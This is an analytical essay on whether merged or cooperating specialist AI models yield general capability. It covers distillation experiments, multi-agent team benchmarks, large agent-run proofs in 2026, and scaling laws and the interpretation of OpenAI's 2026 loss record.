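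A student model trained only to copy its teachers is unlikely to surpass them. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), four specialists each taught one kind of reasoning puzzle. An ordinary student quickly approached their average score of 44.7 and then stopped improving, while a student trained with a method that also checked its answers reached 58.8. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2.5 likewise adds a reward for good results so that no teacher's ability limits the student. In both systems, the improvement beyond the teachers comes from the added signal about which answers are right, not from the number of teachers.

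### Students on joint tasks

Even if a combined model matched every teacher in its own domain, that would not show whether it could use their skills together. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, 2026) taught pairs of skills to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, then tested it on tasks that need both.

| Skills taught | Joint task | Before | After | Best teacher |
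|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and tool use | Fixing faults in real software | 6.63 | 8.05 | 9.84 |
| Mathematics and long documents | Mathematics in long documents (mean of two tests) | 53.1 | 55.2 | about 72.9 |
| Code and long documents | Questions about long code | 44.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

The separate skills improved far more than the joint ones. Training the model in mathematics and long documents raised its score on school mathematics from 83.4 to 95.5 and on long documents from 40.5 to 56.2. Its score on one of the two joint tests rose from 55.4 to 60.6, but its score on the other fell from 50.9 to 49.8. In the third pair, students taught only code or only long documents scored 42 and 40 on the joint task. The student taught both scored 44, the same as before training. Every score on this test is even, as one would expect if it had 50 questions, so a two-point difference may be a single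 question.

The teachers in these experiments were stronger general models that could already do the joint tasks, so the best teacher is a demanding comparison. Results may differ for specialists trained from the student's own base model. Even so, improving at the separate skills did not reliably make the student better at the joint tasks. The method was not obviously the cause, because training one model on both skills by reinforcement learning left a similar gap.

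Wang, Zhou and colleagues got a better result in a small arithmetic experiment, in which they trained three-layer networks on two operations. For both distillation and mixed reinforcement learning, they kept problems that combined the operations out of the training data. Students distilled from teachers trained with reinforcement learning quickly reached about 80–90% accuracy on the combinations. A model can therefore learn to combine skills it was taught separately, at least when the skills are simple. Mixed reinforcement learning eventually did better, and direct training on the combinations reached 100%.

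Training can also make a student worse outside its teachers' domains. When the same researchers distilled mathematics specialists back into copies of their base, the students kept 97% of the specialists' scores on easier tests. On harder competition problems, the students scored 8.6 points below the base and the specialists scored 11.4 points below it. Some of this decline comes from how the tests were grouped, because a test counted as outside the training range if any specialist scored below 97% of the base's result. But students taught by Qwen3-32B, which was generally better than the base, also scored 3.0 points below the base on the harder problems.

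Broader training data reversed the loss. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, replacing a tenth of the school mathematics with more varied problems made the student score higher than the base model on all five tests. In another experiment, a student learned school mathematics from a specialist while practising code with its own base model as the teacher. This raised its score on one competition by 6.7 points, slightly above the base model's score. The breadth of the training data seems to matter at least as much as the choice of teachers.

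### How much the shared base supplied

These recipes show that developers can combine the gains of several specialists in one model. They are much weaker evidence that specialists can give that model its breadth, because the teachers and the student normally start from the same general model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for example, reports that the student for Nemotron 3.5 Super was the checkpoint from which the teachers branched. Twelve specialists may therefore be versions of one broad model, each improved at something it could already do to some extent.

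Several developers treat this shared starting point as a requirement. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) says its distillation succeeded because the student already had a foundation in every target domain, which kept its predictions close to the teachers'. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) explains that feedback is harder to use when teacher and student favour different next tokens. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges the specialists' weights before distillation so that the student starts closer to all of them.

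Using a stronger outside model as a teacher can even make the student worse. *MOPD* (2026) describes replacing the student's mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B, a stronger model with different prediction patterns. Under one version of the training method, the student's normalised overall score fell from about 0.91 to −1.19. The student was also a Qwen3 model, so using a teacher from the same family does not prevent this. Distillation from an outside model can still work, as it did with Qwen3-32B.

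The Japanese mathematics model is a partial exception, since its Japanese parent had trained on a further 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. That training added substantial knowledge as well as improving existing skills. But the base model, Mistral-7B, already scored 55.7 on general Japanese, against 66.1 for that parent, so a good deal of the Japanese ability came from the base.

An experiment could separate the two contributions by varying the base while keeping the specialists' training the same. Researchers could pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on a broad corpus and one on the same corpus with all the chemistry removed. They would then train a chemistry specialist and a statistics specialist from each base on the same data, combine each pair in the same way, and test the combined models on chemistry, statistics, and problems that need both.

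If the two combined models did equally well on the joint problems, the specialists would have supplied what the second base lacked. If the second model learned chemistry but failed the joint problems, using the two fields together would depend on pretraining that included both. Researchers would also need to give each original base many attempts at every problem, because an occasional success would suggest that later training had only made an existing ability more reliable. Comparison with a single model trained on both specialists' data would show whether separate training had reduced performance.

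Removing every trace of chemistry from a web corpus would be hard. An invented programming language would make a cleaner test, because neither base model could have been trained on it. One specialist would learn the language and another would learn, say, tax law, and the combined model would have to write a tax calculator in the new language.

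## General capability from many cooperating systems

Specialists can also stay separate and pass work to one another. Unlike a router or an ensemble, the group can split a job into steps, use one member's result as another's input, and return to an earlier step when something fails. The members are usually agents, which are language models that repeatedly choose an action, such as a web search, and read the result before choosing the next. If a group of agents could do any intellectual task that people can, the group would have general capability even if no single member did.

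### Services that build services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is the fullest statement of this view, and it predates today's agents. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text. A service can still be a broad model, since translating well might draw on knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering.

No fixed list of services would be general, so Drexler includes the service of developing new ones. He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, with each service covering one region like a tile. A new task would go through up to three stages:

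1. The system represents the task as a list of numbers and looks for services with similar lists. This is cheap. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million items in milliseconds.
2. If no existing service fits, a system that has learned how to build services trains a new one. It covers a much wider region, but the first use costs data, computing power and time.
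3. If that fails too, still broader and more expensive AI research systems search for new designs, training methods and data.

Developers had to fill each gap in the imaginary system of 1,000 specialists, whereas Drexler's system would fill its own. In his 2019 talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he concluded that "automated service development is general intelligence".

Much of the generality would then lie in the part that can build any service, which is hardly a specialist like a biology or law model. Drexler would divide that part as well, because AI research consists of many smaller tasks. But when he argues that AI can automate those tasks, he starts by assuming that advances in AI will let it automate all human tasks, including research. Anyone who doubts that combining specialists can yield general capability will doubt that assumption too. Drexler shows how a generally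 capable system could be organised without one general agent at its centre, but not that combining existing specialists would produce such a system.

Drexler also thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating. Since then, single large language models have become good at translation, programming and describing images. His services could all run on such a model, but then the model would supply most of the breadth of capability.

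### A patchwork of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI. They expect this for economic reasons. The strongest general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use many cheaper agents that are good enough at particular jobs. Their concern is safety, since a patchwork could form without anyone noticing. They describe several conditions that would make it more likely:

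- The agents have complementary skills, which can come from their training, their tools or the software around them.
- Shared protocols let agents exchange messages and find tools.
- Connecting and deploying agents is cheap enough for a dense network to form.
- An orchestrator assigns the work, or agents can find and hire one another without one.

Their example is a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse trends. An orchestrator assigns these tasks and writes the summary. They say the group can produce an analysis that no member could produce alone. This depends on the members lacking one another's tools, because a general model with a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code might write the whole report by itself.

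Tomašev and colleagues would count a network as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved tasks that none of its agents could solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. A network that included people would still qualify, in a weaker sense, if the people did only narrow jobs while the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. The agents might be copies of one base model, which would reduce conflict between them. A patchwork could therefore contain no specialists in the sense used for merging.

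*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models the same idea formally. In its model, a team can outperform every solo member when a job needs two skills and no single worker has both. Coordination is a separate ability in the model, so having all the necessary skills somewhere in the network would not be enough. An AI could be better than every person at both skills and still coordinate too poorly for larger teams to bring increasing returns.

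### Who divides up the work

Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He is broadly sympathetic to the prediction that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system outperforms them at nearly everything. But he doubts that limited services could compete with a unified system at the most demanding work.

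One reason is that many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it as he wrote, and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how a service that understood the ideas would pass them to a service that wrote essays. The case for separate services is more convincing in Drexler's examples. A chemical company can train its chemists, accountants and engineers separately because their subjects depend little on one another, and managing the plant overlaps only slightly with each.

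Ngo also points out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need to read, reason and plan, it would be more efficient to build those abilities once. A system that could also learn new tasks as quickly as people do would not need a new service for each task. The specialists in the merging and distillation experiments fit the argument for building shared abilities once, since they usually start as copies of one general model.

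The hardest problem is dividing up a task that no part of the system understands as a whole. For the clinical trial in Brazil, Drexler's search for similar tasks could find a statistics service and a law service, but it would not reveal how their answers affect each other. Ngo argues that any overseer able to combine services for new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world.

He guessed that Drexler would reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. Even then, something would still have to make the first division of the task. That division need not be right at the first attempt, because a system could try several and keep the one that works best, provided it can distinguish good results from bad ones. This is realistic for a computer program with thorough tests, but much less so for the clinical trial, where a mistake in the plan might not show up until the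 trial is over.

Gwern makes a different case against limited systems in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Tool AIs answer questions and leave the actions to people, which slows them down. If a person takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. Agents should also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. And since an agent can always choose not to act, it should do at least as well as a tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

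This objection is strong against a set of specialists that needs a person to connect them, but weaker against Drexler's proposal, in which some services are agents and others choose data and designs for new systems. It also does not imply that one agent would outperform a team of agents.

Agents working as a team have to condense what they know into messages, and the sender may leave out a detail that the recipient needs. A single agent avoids this loss because it keeps everything it has read in one working memory, up to some limit. But a team can divide the reading and cover more material than would fit in one agent's memory. Which effect is larger depends on the task, and researchers have begun to measure it.

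### When several agents beat one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work, while the members of a decentralised team debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between members. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

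| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
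| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%. The results for software and command-line tasks are the least certain, because each used only 20 problems.

The largest gain was on work much like Tomašev and colleagues' example. One agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed the effects on operations, and an orchestrator then combined the findings. A centralised team raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%. Since single agents already solved about a third of the problems, the team may mostly have made an existing ability more reliable. The averages do not show whether the team solved any problem that a single agent would always fail.

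In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third job was needed. The messages between agents used part of a budget that the single agent could use for the task.

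Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In their fitted model, the effect of adding agents changes sign where

0.040 − 0.236 × P = 0

Here P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The solution is P = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The second number is also uncertain because there are only six benchmarks. The rule matched 15 of 16 later cases involving software and command-line tasks. Workbench is an exception, since its best teams did slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time.

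Communication was expensive. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns of reasoning per task, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. With n agents, the number of turns roughly followed

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. If the budget stays the same, each agent has less and less room to think. When the researchers varied the size of the team up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier in decentralised teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents when teams built applications. That is a measure of cost and not of how well the applications worked.

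In a team of agents, an orchestrator can more than make up for the information its messages leave out, but adding more communication channels creates new errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues studied these errors by building on Cemri and colleagues' list of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. Errors from forgetting relevant context occurred at a rate of 15.8–25.2% in single agents and 24.1% in independent teams, but only 8.3% in centralised teams, where the orchestrator could combine information from the agents. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8% in centralised teams to 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have more communication channels.

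A result from the web benchmark bears on Ngo's point about the overseer. For all three companies' models, centralised teams did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. Apparently, the model dividing the work did not need to be the most capable member of the team. But even the weak orchestrators were general language models that knew something about every subject, so this doesn't show that a narrow component could divide the work.

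Most of the teams were copies of one model with different instructions. In a small test of 13 mixed teams, the centralised ones averaged 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. The decentralised ones scored 2.0 points above, mostly because of their stronger member. The models in these mixed teams differed in size or manufacturer, not in the field they had trained on. Kim, Gu and colleagues leave teams of domain specialists for future work. A direct test would give the same tools and total budget to a team of specialists, a team of copies of their common base model, and one generalist, then compare them on tasks that need several fields.

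### The agent teams of 2026

Far larger teams of agents appeared in 2026. In September, OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. It proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can lead to infinite speeds even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof ran about 10,000 agents at once, and the effort took about 88 hours.

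The agents were instances of one general model, not specialists in different fields. OpenAI says its internal model powered all of them, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes them as running on a single unreleased model. OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run. Two other systems helped. Codex, a coding agent, collected useful ideas from the different groups, and the general model GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing a version of the proof that a computer could check. The run is impressive evidence of what many copies of a strong model can do together, but it cannot show whether combining narrower models would produce general capability.

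The agents differed in their instructions. OpenAI's researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try a variety of approaches. After nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without friction in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also passed ideas between groups. Because people set the objective and did some of the coordinating, the run does not meet even the weaker version of Tomašev and colleagues' test. It also covered only one field.

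The agents also built on a human plan. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's result relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one with infinite speeds, but it needed an outside force that was still not smooth. The remaining step was to smooth that force.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. The 10,000 agents therefore averaged 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, which suggests that they worked alone for long stretches. The teams in Kim, Gu and colleagues' experiments shared an average of only 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. Small teams may be best when the budget is fixed, but that limit on team size need not apply to a company willing to spend "millions of dollars"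 on one problem, the figure given in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI did not report whether a single agent could have found the proof with the same total number of tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, it would have needed about 41 years to write them. Using a team made the work far faster, but it may not have achieved anything that a single agent could never have done.

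Anthropic's largest published proof project of the year also used copies of a general assistant rather than domain specialists. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, proving more than 30,000 intermediate theorems along the way. The task suited a team unusually well because Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had already worked out the proof in the 1990s, so the agents had a guide for dividing the work, and a computer could check each piece separately.

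## What a scaling law for loss states

The agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof were copies of one general model, so much of what they achieved depended on how well OpenAI had trained it. Developers plan pretraining with scaling laws, and Wang and colleagues' merging law is a variation on these. A pretraining law predicts the loss of a larger model, or of one trained on more data, if nothing else changes. Over several years developers change nearly everything else, so a pretraining law cannot by itself explain the sharp fall in loss that OpenAI reported in November 2026.

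### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Jared Kaplan (now Anthropic's chief science officer), Sam McCandlish and colleagues established the method for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data was plentiful, the loss depended on the number of parameters, N. When the model was large enough, it depended on the number of training tokens, D:

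L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Making the model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. Neither formula has a floor, so an infinitely large model with unlimited data would have a loss of zero, which is impossible for text with any unpredictability. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues knew this, and calculated that their formulas would begin to contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. They conjectured that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of how unpredictable language is.

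Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), combined size and data in one formula and gave it a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. To fit the formula, the researchers trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Each run gave a value of N, a value of D and a final loss. A program then searched for the five constants that brought the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. It compared the logarithms of the losses and gave large errors less weight than ordinary least squares would, so that a few odd runs would distort the fit less. It also started from many guesses, because the search can end at a poor solution.

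The result was E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. (People usually quote the rounded values 1.69, 0.34 and 0.28, but rounding β alone can shift a prediction by 0.02.)

For a model the size of Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size term is 0.085 and the data term is 0.142, so the predicted loss is 1.921. Training on ten times as much data would multiply the data term by 10^(−0.2849), or 0.52, and leave the size term unchanged. The extra 12.6 trillion tokens would lower the loss by 0.068, to 1.852, and raise the model's typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean) from 14.6% to 15.7%. The next tenfold increase would lower the loss by about half as much.

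The formula is most useful for deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It used roughly as much computation as Chinchilla, but the formula predicts a higher loss for it, 1.967, because its data term is much larger.

### How uncertain the floor is

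Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish their measurements. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues recovered about 240 of them from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart and refitted the same formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, refit |
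|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 1.852 | 1.931 |
| 70 billion | Unlimited | 1.779 | 1.899 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 |

For a small model well inside the measured range, the original fit and the refit agree to within 0.001. The gap widens as the model and the data grow, and the two fits' floors differ by 0.124. Ten times more data would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by 0.068 under the original fit, so the difference between the floors is almost twice that improvement. Under the refit, the same increase in data would have lowered the loss by 0.043.

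The refit is better because the original program stopped searching too early and the published error ranges were too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that justifying ranges that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The refit's standard error for E is about 0.03, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.76 to 1.88 if the formula has the right shape.

The floor is hard to pin down because a change in one constant can be offset by changes in the others. The invented curve with E = 1.5, A = 1 and α = 0.5 gives losses of 2.000, 1.750 and 1.625 at x = 4, 16 and 64. A curve with E = 1.44, A = 0.974 and α = 0.4 gives the same losses at 4 and 64 and differs by 0.012 at 16. If the loss varied by that much between repeated training runs, three measurements would not be enough to tell which floor was right. The laws of 2020 are a more extreme case, since they fitted their data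 well with no floor.

E also need not equal the true entropy of the text, which is the lowest average loss any predictor could achieve on it. Suppose every model in the experiment could read only the previous 2,000 tokens. None of them, however large, could use a clue from an earlier chapter, so the fitted floor would include the extra loss from missing such clues. A model that could read more of the preceding text could get below that floor without contradicting the fit.

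### What a law holds fixed

The constants in a scaling law apply only while the training mixture, the test text and the tokenizer stay the same. If a developer doubles the share of code in the training mixture, the model will probably predict code better and may predict novels worse, so the constants for both will change. The formula counts tokens from a textbook and tokens from spam equally. It also treats every token as new, so it counts text repeated ten times as if it were ten times as much new text.

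Architecture changes how much each parameter and token reduces the loss. Ludziejewski and colleagues needed extra terms in their scaling law to cover networks with different numbers of experts. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their constants to dense transformers of a particular design, so the constants are little help in predicting the loss of a design that nobody had tried in 2022.

Details of the training recipe can change the practical advice drawn from a scaling law. According to the 2020 results, a developer with ten times more computation should make the model about five times larger and use a little under twice as much data. According to the 2022 results, the developer should increase both by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it gradually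 over a run, and the model improves a good deal as it falls. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule for every amount of data, so short runs ended while the learning rate was still high, and their loss was worse than it would have been with a schedule of the right length. This made small amounts of data look less useful, relative to model size, than they were.

The last condition is the range of scale that the fit covers. Chinchilla had more than four times as many parameters as the largest models in the fit, so its predicted loss was an extrapolation. Developers routinely extrapolate this way, often successfully, but the gap between the two sets of constants shows how a small error inside the range can grow outside it.

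Wang and colleagues' merging law has all these conditions and adds a fixed pool of specialists and a fixed amount of training for each.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses OpenAI had recorded for 13 base models on the company's own code. The Chinese news report *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (Huxiu, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Later losses in the record fall below 0.8.

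These values are all far below Hoffmann and colleagues' floor of 1.69, but they don't contradict it, because that floor is for a different mixture of text. Code is full of closing brackets, repeated names and standard phrases that are easy to predict. In the merging experiments, eight merged 32B specialists had an even lower average loss of 0.463, well below the losses of OpenAI's best models, on problems with solutions that another language model had written. The merge's loss was lower because its test text was more predictable, so the result doesn't show that a merge of open 32B models beats GPT-6.2 Astra.

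Converting losses to bits per character or per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer but not the effect of the choice of text, since a byte of code and a byte of poetry are not equally hard to predict. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 domains of English and code, so that researchers would not have to assume that the loss on one kind of text carries over to others.

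Two days after the record came out, Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluator METR, fitted two connected straight lines to it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also plotted.

The ratio of seven is uncertain because the later line is based on only a few models. METR gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

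The slow trend was not very steady either. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, roughly as much as the fitted line falls between 2022 and February 2026. Mowshowitz points out that it then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. So part of the steep fall in 2026 returned OpenAI's models to a loss the company had already reached with a larger model.

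### Why a trend over time is not a scaling law

A scaling law relates loss to something a developer can increase, such as training computation. OpenAI's chart has dates on the horizontal axis, so it does not show a scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training computation on that axis. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

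For a power law with a floor, the connection between the two kinds of curve is simple. If a developer increases x over time, then

rate at which loss falls = α × g × (L − E)

where g is the growth rate of x, measured as the yearly change in its natural logarithm. If x grows by the same percentage every year, g is constant, and the fall slows down as L gets closer to E. On one fixed curve, steady growth therefore produces a slowdown, never an acceleration.

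A sevenfold acceleration on a fixed curve would require g, the exponential growth rate of training computation, to rise at least sevenfold. If OpenAI had been tripling its training computation every year, it would have had to start multiplying it by 3⁷, or 2,187, each year, which is absurd. But if it had been increasing computation by only 30% a year, multiplying it by 1.3⁷, or about 6.3, each year would be nearly enough. Scaling alone therefore can't easily explain the sharp bend in the record unless scaling had almost stopped beforehand.

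The alternative is to move to a different curve. Suppose a developer on the invented curve (E = 1.5, A = 1, α = 0.5) finds a recipe that makes each unit of x as useful as four units were before. The new curve is

L = 1.5 + (4x)^(−0.5)

At x = 16, the loss is now 1.625 instead of 1.750. The old recipe would have needed x = 64 to reach 1.625. The floor is unchanged here, but a recipe could lower it too, for instance by using data closer to the test text or giving the model a longer context.

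Now suppose the developer trains one model a year, with x = 4, 16 and 64, and adopts the new recipe in the third year. The losses are 2.000, 1.750 and 1.563. With the old recipe, the third would have been 1.625. The first two results lie on one curve and the third lies on another, so a single curve fitted to all three would have constants that described neither recipe. In the same way, extending OpenAI's line into 2027 means forecasting how fast its researchers, budgets and computers will improve, and Hoffmann and colleagues' formula does not support such a forecast.

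### Explanations for the fall in 2026

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump mostly matches what the public already knew. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then produced a model codenamed Spud in about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit earlier. The estimated five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 also leaves room for another very large training run, which outside estimates put at three to four months.

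This explanation combines resumed scaling with a backlog of research, and the two reinforce each other. A larger training run lowers the loss along a curve, a better recipe changes the curve, and a developer who does both in the same model gets both gains at once. Larsen and colleagues warn of the same mechanism under limits on perplexity. If developers keep discovering better methods but do not use them, progress could catch up very quickly once the limit is lifted. OpenAI's pause may have had a similar effect by accident.

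On 4 December Kaplan published a loss curve for Anthropic's models, measured on different text. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This offers some support for the idea that much of the bend in OpenAI's curve came from a pause that Anthropic did not have. A cause that affected both companies equally would explain this less well.

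AI-assisted research is the main candidate for such a shared cause. OpenAI says that Codex, its coding agent, has contributed to insights about pretraining. According to Huxiu, the company also reported that agents could finish 46% of two- to four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recounts METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the speedup. The speedup was measured using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not loss.

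AI assistance is a poor explanation for the start of OpenAI's fall, because OpenAI must have designed and begun training the models released around February and March well before then, when its agents were weaker than in March. Agents may have contributed much more to the models of the following autumn. Pachocki places a possible avalanche of advances around 2027, so he does not seem to regard the 2026 figures as it.

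The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the graph may instead be an artefact of the measurement. Newer models train with more emphasis on code, and OpenAI tested them on code, so their loss could have fallen faster on this dataset than on text in general. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. Such a change in the training mixture is plausible, since Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from working out how much code to include.

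In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov checked this concern on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their base models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for tokenizer differences. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and he concluded that testing on code does not matter much.

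Ivanov's result makes a pure artefact less likely, but a partial one is still possible. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and large models tend to predict every kind of text better than small ones, which alone would produce a strong correlation. One company could still have gained an extra few hundredths on code by shifting its training towards it. OpenAI's total fall, from GPT-4's level to below 0.8, is a little over 0.1, so a few hundredths would be a substantial part of it. Ivanov also found weaker correlations between individual datasets than between the mixtures, and OpenAI used a single dataset.

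A tokenizer change could have affected the earlier part of the graph. If the tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as before will have a loss of 0.958 per token instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the switch would have hidden an improvement of nearly 0.05. The curve before 2026 would look flatter than it should, and the bend would look sharper. The switch would not explain the fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

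Resumed scaling and a backlog of research together are the best-supported explanation for the start of the fall, and AI assistance probably added more as the year went on. The measurement problems could change the ratio of seven considerably, but they are unlikely to have produced the whole fall. If the backlog was the main cause, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used it up, but if AI research is increasingly responsible, the fall could continue or get steeper. Plotting losses on several kinds of text against training computation would help distinguish these explanations. Scaling with an unchanged recipe would put the new models on the old curve, while a better recipe would put them below it. A shift towards code would also put them below it for code, but much less so for other text.

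## From lower loss to better performance on tasks

The fall in the loss of OpenAI's models matters to users only if the models also got better at tasks. The argument from specialists to AGI likewise assumes that lower loss means better performance. This link is strong among models trained on the same data, but it is much less reliable for any single task, and post-training can raise a model's scores a lot without changing the base model's loss.

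### Models with equal loss

A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger model trained on less. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues found that models with the same loss did about equally well on benchmarks, regardless of size. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite two other groups that found the same. They consider the correlation between loss and benchmark performance surprisingly strong, though most of their work is about exceptions to it.

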